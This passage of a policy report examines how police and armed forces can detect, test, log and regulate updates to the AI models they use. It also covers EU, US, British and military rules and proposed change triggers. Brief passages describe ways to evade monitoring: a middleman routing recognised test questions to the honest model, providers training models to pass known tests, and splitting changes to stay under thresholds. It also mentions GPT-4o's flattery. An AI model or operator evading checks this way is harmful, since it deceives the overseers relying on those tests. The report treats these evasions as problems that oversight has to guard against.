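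The method gave the correct verdict more than 99.5% of the time for these models, but this average barely reflects false alarms, because for each model it covered 15 substitutes and only one honest service. At the test's target false alarm rate of 5%, errors against the honest service would lower the average by only about 0.3 percentage points. A force that checked an honest supplier every day would still accuse it wrongly about 18 times a year. The force should repeat a failed check before complaining, especially since different instructions or settings can also trigger an alarm when the model is the right one.

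*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) detects when one model has been substituted for another by asking obscure factual questions, including some that a particular model consistently gets wrong. The method caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the correct model. Checking GPT-6 Astra, one of the most expensive models, cost about $0.67.

Problems that affect only some requests, such as Anthropic's 2025 routing errors, are harder to detect. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) caught 85% of cases in which 30% of requests went to another model, among pairs of models their method could distinguish well. The number of requests needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share affected, so a fault that affects 3% of requests takes about ten times as many to find as one that affects 30%. A dishonest middleman could also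 recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model.

### How many tests are enough

These methods detect that something has changed, but a force also needs to know whether the change affects its work. Suppose it sends 500 realistic requests to its model in March and another 500 in April. The model refuses 20 of them in March and 35 in April, so refusals have risen from 4% to 7%. Taken together, the refusal rate is 5.5%. A standard test divides the increase by the amount that chance would typically produce:

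z = (0.07 − 0.04) ÷ √(0.055 × 0.945 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 2.1

Testers usually investigate when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. This result is just within those limits. If the model never changed and the force repeated the comparison every month for a year, it would have nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but delay the discovery of real changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this trade-off as central to monitoring.

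If the force uses the same 500 requests in both months, it can count how many responses changed in each direction. If 15 requests went from an answer to a refusal and none went the other way, the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 30 went one way and 15 the other, much of the difference may come from the model's ordinary variation.

Detecting smaller changes takes far more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 4% to 5%, the force would need about 6,700 requests each month. Rare failures also take many tests to detect. An army needs 299 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of 1%. By the same calculation, a force whose model leaves a threat out of one summary in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the force ran only 500 tests, it would have a 61% chance of seeing no failures. If it then used the model for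 100,000 complaints a year, the model would leave out about 100 threats a year.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. If a tester starts out thinking a model is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000, then after 520 tests without a failure she should still put the chance of the higher rate at about 43%, down from 50%, so the tests give her almost no evidence about which rate is right.

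More hopefully, Kaur finds that well-aimed tests can replace many ordinary ones. In one of her illustrations, a testing procedure makes a dangerous model fail nine times in ten and an acceptable one only once in ten. A single trial without a failure then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary tests when failures are rare. These rates are invented, and designing such a procedure may be difficult. Still, a police force worried that its model misses threats would probably learn more from testing it on a few hundred complaints with a threat buried in a long, confused statement than on thousands of typical ones.

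### Keeping records that someone can check

All these tests describe how a model generally behaves. To examine one decision, an investigator needs a record made at the time. The record should contain:

- the full input, including any documents the search tool supplied
- the original output and every change a person made to it
- the version of the model and the instructions, filters and settings around it
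- the time, and the name of the person who used the result

With such a record, the inspector investigating the faulty summary of a domestic violence complaint could try to reproduce the mistake, if the old version was still available.

A record is weak evidence if the police can quietly edit it after a complaint. One solution is to link the entries with hashes:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Each log entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the previous hash, so altering an old record changes every hash after it. The police could still recalculate the whole chain to hide a change, so they should send the latest hash to a court or inspectorate every day. The outside body learns nothing about the cases from a hash, but can later use it to check whether someone has rewritten the log.

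Chaining the log's entries together with hashes does not prove that an entry was true when someone made it, or that every use of the model has an entry. The software should therefore write the log automatically. The log will also hold victims' statements and photographs of innocent people, so it needs strict limits on access and a date for deletion. Deleting an entry's contents while keeping its hash leaves the chain intact.

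On a hosted service, the model version in the log is only what the provider reports. Outside monitoring can partly make up for this. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that repeatedly tests hosted models and records stable periods and detected changes. If a police log shows that a model wrote a summary on 3 March, and the monitor detected a change on 1 March, an investigator knows not to rely on tests from February.

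### Proving what a server is running

Hardware attestation could provide stronger proof, because a computer's chips certify what it is running. A protected area of the server loads the software, and the hardware calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have. The force's computer checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the approved version, and sends the case file only if the signature is valid and the hashes match.

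The same technology, called confidential computing, can protect the data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Intel and Nvidia hardware can keep requests, answers and weights encrypted while a model runs, so the company operating the server cannot read or alter them.

Speed no longer seems to be the main obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. The Blackwell study found that protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones after engineers had adjusted the software and settings. On an older Nvidia chip, however, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of capacity, and the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous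 requests. These studies did not measure how well the protection resists an attack.

Cloud companies including Microsoft and Google already sell confidential computing, so a government could probably use it for a model whose weights it holds. It is much less developed as a check on the leading commercial models, since no provider in Abraham and Bucknall's study documented a way for customers to confirm that they are using the version the provider tested. To make this possible, a provider would have to publish the hash of the tested version and include the filters and instructions in the measurement. The measured software would also have to check the weights as it loads them, or the proof would cover only the program that runs the model.

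Even then, attestation shows which system is running, not whether it works well. It also requires trust in the chip maker, because anyone who stole a signing key could produce false proofs. A purely mathematical proof would avoid this, but one such method is far too slow for a busy service. Chauvin and colleagues noted in 2025 that it took several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

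### What it costs to freeze a model

A frozen model keeps its security flaws, so a force that delays a fix remains exposed to attacks that may by then be public. Waiting weeks for a full set of tests would be unwise. A sensible compromise is to install an urgent fix at once, keep the old version ready to restore, and finish the tests within days. The force should also mark in its log every output produced before the tests are finished, so that staff can review those cases if the fix caused new mistakes.

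A force that gets three months' notice of a hosted model's retirement has little time to write its tests, run them and retrain its staff, so it needs to have the tests ready beforehand. A force that holds the model's weights itself doesn't face this deadline, but somebody has to maintain the old software and find hardware that still runs it.

Outside researchers cannot send test requests to a model on a classified network, so military staff have to do the testing themselves. Secrecy may also prevent them from showing the supplier the examples that a new version failed. An inspector with the right clearance could compare hashes to confirm that the network runs the version an independent laboratory tested, without telling the laboratory what the military uses it for. For a government-only model such as Claude Gov, this would work only if the laboratory also had access to that model.

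Tests become outdated too. A model may keep passing tests written in peacetime and then fail when an enemy starts using decoys, new slang or a different language. The institution has to keep adding recent cases to its tests, and someone has to work out the correct answers by hand. If the institution has moved the people who did that work to other jobs, it may have nobody left who can tell whether the model is right.

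## Laws, policies and proposals for overseeing changes

A police force can test each new version of a model and keep good records without being legally required to, but this work costs money and is easy to put off. How much a law helps depends on which changes it covers, who must be told about them, who retests the system and who is exempt. The EU has the most detailed rules for policing, though most do not apply yet. Armed forces largely write their own rules.

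### When an update creates a new system in EU law

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that identify people's faces from a distance and some that police use in investigations, for instance to judge how reliable evidence is. Before putting one on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

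Under the EU's AI Act, an update requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires the new assessment even if only the customer who already has the system will use it.

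The definition suits AI models because it depends on what a change does, not on which part of the system it alters. A new filter could count even if the weights stay the same. But a provider has to measure an update's effects to know whether the update needs a new assessment, and one that tests carelessly may sincerely believe a change is minor.

Many ordinary changes are hard to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the Brussels think tank CERRE in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gives the example of software that ranks job applicants. The employer might retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. The vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside it with a newer one that significantly changes its accuracy. CERRE finds it uncertain whether any of these changes is a substantial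 modification.

In 2024, British police chiefs lowered the threshold for face searches, which is much like lowering the shortlist score. A lower threshold requires no change to the code, but it puts more innocent people in the results. A supplier that moves its report-writing product to a new OpenAI model is in the same position as the vendor of the hiring software.

CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples, as European regulators already do for software in medical devices. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission's draft guidelines on the more basic question of which systems are high-risk had come out in May, after missing a February deadline.

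### Changes that the provider plans in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in the first one. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after its release is not a substantial modification if the provider specified the change at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The general definition of a substantial modification goes further and excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned. For example, a face-matching supplier could plan to retrain its algorithm every year on images from new cameras and commit to keeping the error rate for each ethnic group below a stated limit.

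CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment. A provider might write that it will replace the language model in its product with "an equivalent or better one" whenever the developer retires the current model. If the assessor accepted that wording, the largest change the product is likely to undergo would need no new assessment.

Providers assess most police systems on the Act's list themselves. For face identification, they may do so only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise an outside body must assess the system, and if the system is for police, that body is the market surveillance authority, a public regulator. The Commission's page gives the 2024 wording of Article 43, which the EU amended in July 2026.

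According to the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification did not affect. This is reasonable for a machine whose new brake cannot affect its lights. With a trained model, it is much harder to know what an update has left unchanged. A supplier that improved face matching in poor light would still need to check that its algorithm had not become worse at matching older women.

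A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another that nobody has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider retrains its model on more recent patients, as planned, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly people. But a given score now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may work less well. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification on its own, and it is unclear who should test the two together. The same could happen on a military platform if a new image model passed higher scores to the software that ranks targets.

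### What European police must know and record

Providers must list their planned changes in the instructions for use, along with the system's expected lifetime and the software updates it will need. Before buying a system, a force can learn what may change. It has less protection against other changes. Facchini found no notice period in the Act for changes to the model behind a high-risk system.

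The Act requires a police supplier and the company whose model it uses to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier needs. This contract would be a good place for a clause requiring notice of changes to the model. The supplier must also monitor its product throughout its lifetime, which is difficult if the company changes the model without announcing it.

A police force that substantially modifies a system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. This exception could leave a force with little help if it builds a suspect-ranking tool on a general-purpose assistant. If detectives only use the assistant to summarise complaints, it is less clear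 whether the high-risk rules apply. CERRE sees the same uncertainty when personnel staff use an assistant to summarise CVs.

High-risk systems must keep automatic logs. For systems that identify faces from a distance, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the images that led to a match and the people who checked the results. They need not record the version of the algorithm or the threshold, and without these an investigator cannot tell which test results apply. They also need not include images that produced no match, so if an update made the system miss wanted people, an inspector might have no images to retest it on.

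Police must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If a case lasted as long as Angela Lipps's, a European force that kept its logs for only the minimum period might delete the record of the search around the time a judge dismissed the charges. Police must also document each search of recorded images in the case file, which may be kept longer, but the Act does not explicitly require the file to identify the model version.

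Most public bodies must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they first use it. They must revise this assessment if they consider it out of date. An update that shifts false matches from one group to another should lead to a revision, if the police force notices the shift.

Several exceptions apply to police. Two qualified people must normally confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, but national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement where it would be disproportionate. A force that has reason to think its system presents a risk must stop using it and inform the supplier and the regulator, but does not have to share sensitive operational data. The supplier may therefore learn that an update has gone wrong without seeing the cases that would help fix it.

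A supplier can also classify a system as low-risk if it only does preparatory work for a decision. The supplier of a tool that summarises evidence for a detective might argue that the tool qualifies. A regulator can overrule the supplier.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for policing and the other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

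Systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed. A police supplier that gets its product into service by November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for 32 months if it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives the supplier a reason to delay significant improvements or describe them as minor.

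### Federal agencies and California police

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on the US government's use of AI. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, a definition that covers many law-enforcement uses. Agencies must design the monitoring to detect changes to the system and to how and where they use it.

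This is better than the European trigger in one respect, because the agency must look for changes whether or not the provider considers them important. But the agency does its own testing and largely decides what to do about a change it finds. Its chief AI officer can also waive the requirements for a particular use.

M-25-22, which covers purchasing, tells agencies to have vendors give notice before adding new AI features or components. It is debatable whether replacing a model with a newer version adds a component, so an agency that wants notice of new versions should require it in the contract.

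Neither memorandum covers national security systems, a legal category that includes computers for intelligence work, weapons and military command. The memoranda also do not bind state and local police, who do most of the policing in the United States. They could apply to a face search by the FBI, for example, but not to one by the West Fargo police.

California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, regulates police reports written with AI but not the AI models themselves. Each such report must name the program used and state that AI helped write it. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they checked the facts. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, and must record who used the program and which recordings the program drew on.

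Under SB 524, an update does not trigger any duty, not even to retest the software. Even so, the law would probably do more than the AI Act for the man whose "yeah" became a confession, because it preserves the draft that his lawyer needs to compare with the final report. But the law requires the label to name only the program, not the model version, so the label would not help prosecutors find other reports drafted by a faulty version.

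### Britain's equality duty and planned law

Britain has no law specifically about police facial recognition, but a court has applied a general one to it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man who had challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. It found, among other things, that the force had breached its equality duty by never properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges accepted that the manufacturer might have commercial reasons for keeping details of its training data confidential, but held that the force still had to meet its own duty.

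A police force has this equality duty for as long as it uses the software, so a test of last year's version is weak evidence of compliance after an update. But equality law does not specify which changes require a new test or whom the police must inform. The Information Commissioner's Office learned of the bias in the national database's algorithm more than a year after police chiefs did, although the duty applied throughout.

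The Home Office's planned law and watchdog could fill these gaps. The events of 2024 suggest that the watchdog should be told about new thresholds as well as new algorithms, before they take effect. Police chiefs raised and lowered the threshold within weeks, so an annual inspection could have missed both changes. A rule about thresholds would also restrict a decision that the Home Office has so far left to police as operational policy, and the forces that complained about losing leads in 2024 would probably object.

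### Rules for military systems

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company operates them. Many products have both military and civilian customers, and the Act still covers their civilian uses. If a company sells the same face-matching algorithm to an army and a police force, it must assess the police product, but the Act sets no requirements for the army's. The army may benefit from the police tests, but only if it receives the same version.

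The Pentagon's main rule on changed weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it reissued in January 2023. Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before use. After a weapon has passed its operational tests, any further change, including one that results from machine learning, requires more testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers must run regression tests on the software. They must also identify any new operating states, such as a new way of searching for or tracking a target, and each of these needs further tests.

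On paper, this trigger is stricter than the EU's because it covers every change. But the search for new operating states works best with conventional software, where engineers can list those states. A new image-recognition model could leave the list unchanged and still begin to mistake ambulances for military lorries. Testers would have to compare the old and new versions on a large set of images to find that fault.

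The armed forces test their own weapons, and a separate Pentagon office oversees the operational tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. A rule requiring retesting after every change is less effective if there are too few testers, especially when models change every few months.

Much military AI is also either outside the directive or not clearly covered by it. The directive excludes cyber operations and applies to weapon systems, including those that point out targets to a human operator. It is unclear whether it covers a separate platform such as Maven, although a mistake in Maven's list of proposed targets could kill as many people as a fault in a missile. For models like Claude Gov, the Pentagon has relied on its own tests before installation and on contract terms.

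Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, and the 2025 act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act adds notice of waivers and requires the Pentagon to develop a common method for assessing AI models, which could eventually include rules on updates. Under the reporting duties alone, Congress would not learn that the Pentagon had replaced the model inside an approved weapon.

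Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to repeat this review when a modification alters a weapon's function. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Governments rarely publish these reviews, so outsiders can seldom tell whether an update led to one.

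An American-led declaration on military AI from 2023, endorsed by more than 50 countries, calls on governments to make sure that systems which learn or update continuously have not lost critical safety features, for instance by monitoring them. The declaration is not binding and has no inspectors. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons could produce binding rules, but they proceed by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The talks also focus on weapons, which leaves out most of the software that helps officers choose targets.

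### How medicine approves changes in advance

American medical regulators have faced the same problem, because makers of medical software want to improve it often but a full application for every version would be slow. Since 2022 the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which covers specified future changes. The agency issued its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

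A plan has three parts. The maker first describes each change it wants to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result, release it and inform users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on lung scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from a new brand of scanner if the new version finds at least as many tumours and raises no more false alarms. If the new version passes, the company can release it without returning to the FDA; otherwise, the company has to keep the old version or try again. The company would need a new application to make the software look for heart disease as well, because that would change the device's purpose.

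The maker commits to a pass mark before it knows the results, so it cannot later choose one that its newest version happens to meet. A plan for police face searches could also set specific pass marks, such as finding the right person in at least 99% of searches and returning a false candidate in no more than 0.1% of searches for any ethnic group. Based on the National Physical Laboratory's figures, Cognitec's algorithm would have failed at all five thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90. It missed too many people at the two highest thresholds and produced too many false matches at the other three. Idemia's algorithm would have passed at a wide range of thresholds.

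The FDA can reject a vague plan for changes, but American police have no equivalent regulator. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes will apply to European police, but the providers of most of their systems will judge their own plans. Without an independent reviewer, such a plan could become a way to avoid scrutiny.

A device maker controls its own software, but a police supplier may depend on a language model that another company can retire with three months' notice. The supplier therefore cannot honestly promise that the next model will pass. At most, it can promise not to install a model that fails, and to stop offering the product if it has no model that passes.

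Testing is also easier in medicine, where a biopsy can show whether a mark on a scan was a tumour. Intelligence agencies often have no such check, and their opponents may try to deceive them. An enemy who learned which vehicles an army used in its tests could disguise its own vehicles, so the army would have to show its test plan to a reviewer with security clearance instead of publishing a summary.

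### Matching the duty to the change

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each leading to a different duty. They designed the system mainly for models that companies offer over a network.

A capability trigger applies when an update shifts a model's results on a set of benchmark tests beyond a threshold, significantly changes what the model refuses to do, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The provider must then fully evaluate the model. The update could also affect who counts as the provider under the AI Act.

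A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far from their earlier pattern. It could also apply when the model follows a required format less reliably. The provider must then update its documentation, whether or not it knows the cause.

A component trigger applies when the provider changes something around the model, such as its standing instructions, filters, search tools, routing or computing time. The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed period, even if it has not shown that the change made any difference. This avoids the main weakness of the EU definition.

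These triggers would have caught many of the changes that caused trouble. The July 2025 edit to Grok's instructions would have set off the component trigger, though the chatbot was offline within 16 hours, probably before any reporting deadline. GPT-4o's flattery might have set off the drift trigger if the prompts had included emotional conversations. But no trigger would have applied when a British police chief lowered a face-search threshold, because the proposal covers providers and the police made that change themselves. A version for policing would need to cover the deployer's settings too.

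Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for people who test models in good faith for auditing, oversight or academic research, because many companies' terms could discourage outside tests. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial motive and notify the provider within a set time. The rule against commercial motives would need careful wording, since an expert witness paid by a defendant is arguably working commercially.

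Facchini proposes that a retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a changed technical fingerprint should lead to a new audit. Companies usually leave such events to their IT staff. Facchini also proposes that every response include a record of the model the customer asked for, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the system.

With such a record, an inspector would not have to work out the version from dates, though she would still have to trust the provider. A change that nobody announces or detects would not lead to a new audit, so police would still need occasional scheduled tests.

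Facchini also proposes auditing a property across successive models from a provider. A force could learn from this which biases tend to persist, but not how often the version it currently uses makes mistakes.

### Gaming, secrecy and cost

A company that knows the tests can train its models to pass them, even if the models' behaviour gets worse elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall accept that this could happen and suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders tests that the company has never seen. They expect this to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

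Providers could also divide a large change into small ones. Suppose a rule requires a new evaluation when a model's refusal rate rises by more than two percentage points. A provider could make ten updates that each raise the rate by one point, taking it from 4% to 14% without triggering an evaluation. To prevent this, testers should compare each version with the last one that was fully evaluated, rather than with the version immediately before it.

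With any numerical threshold, someone still has to decide which behaviour matters. Abraham and Bucknall give their thresholds only as illustrations and leave this question open. A police force might tolerate a large change in the style of its summaries but not one more summary that omits a threat to kill, and the provider of a general-purpose model may never have tested for such omissions. The force or its regulator would have to write those tests.

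The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold details of a change from the public than from customers and regulators. The full text of a new filter could help an attacker get around it, and details of a military update could reveal what an army is looking for. But a provider can publish the date of a change without its contents, give customers enough detail to test it, and show the rest to a regulator. For classified systems, an inspector with security clearance could take the regulator's place. Such inspection would be slower and less open than public scrutiny, and it depends on the inspector being free to report problems to a parliament.

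Cost is the hardest objection to answer. If every release under DeepSeek's alias had triggered a new bias audit, a New York employer whose hiring tool used that alias would have needed about six audits a year instead of one. Small changes to filters and routing can be much more frequent, and a notice for each would make the important ones easy to miss. Strict rules could also favour the largest companies, which can spread the expense over more customers. They could delay urgent security fixes too, unless they allowed companies to test those fixes after release.

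Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist for these reasons and because they would lose some flexibility. They point out that aviation, medicine and the drug industry already follow formal rules on changes. Those industries usually change their products less often than AI companies do, but the comparison still shows that such rules need not stop progress.

Lighter requirements for minor changes would keep costs down. Logging a note costs little, and automatic checks for drift can cost a few dollars a year. Only a large shift needs a full evaluation, and police forces that use the same product could share it. British forces already do something similar, since one laboratory's tests cover the algorithm they all use in the national database.

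### How the instruments compare

The table includes the two proposals, which have no legal force.

| Instrument | What triggers action | Who must hear about it | Who retests | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Users learn of planned changes in advance | Usually the provider, sometimes a regulator | Military and national security, older systems for a time |
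| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Changes found by monitoring, new AI features | The agency, through its contract | The agency | National security systems, state and local police, waivers |
| California SB 524 | Each report written with AI, not an update | Readers of the report | Nobody | Police work other than reports |
| British equality duty | No listed changes, but the duty is continuous | Nobody in particular | The police force | No list of exempt updates |
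| Directive 3000.09 | Any change after operational testing | Officials inside the Pentagon | The armed forces | Cyber operations, and possibly targeting platforms |
| 2023 declaration on military AI | Learning or continuous updates | Nobody | Each government | Countries that have not endorsed it |
| FDA change plan | A change outside the approved plan | The FDA, and users as the plan provides | The maker, by a method the FDA has approved | Changes within the plan need no new application |
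| Abraham and Bucknall's proposal | A shift in capability, drift, or a changed component | The public or a regulator, depending on the rules | The provider, with protection for outside testers | Open-weight models, for now |
| Facchini's proposal | Retirement, redirection or a changed fingerprint | The deployer, with a version record in every response | The deployer or its auditor | Models that the deployer hosts itself |
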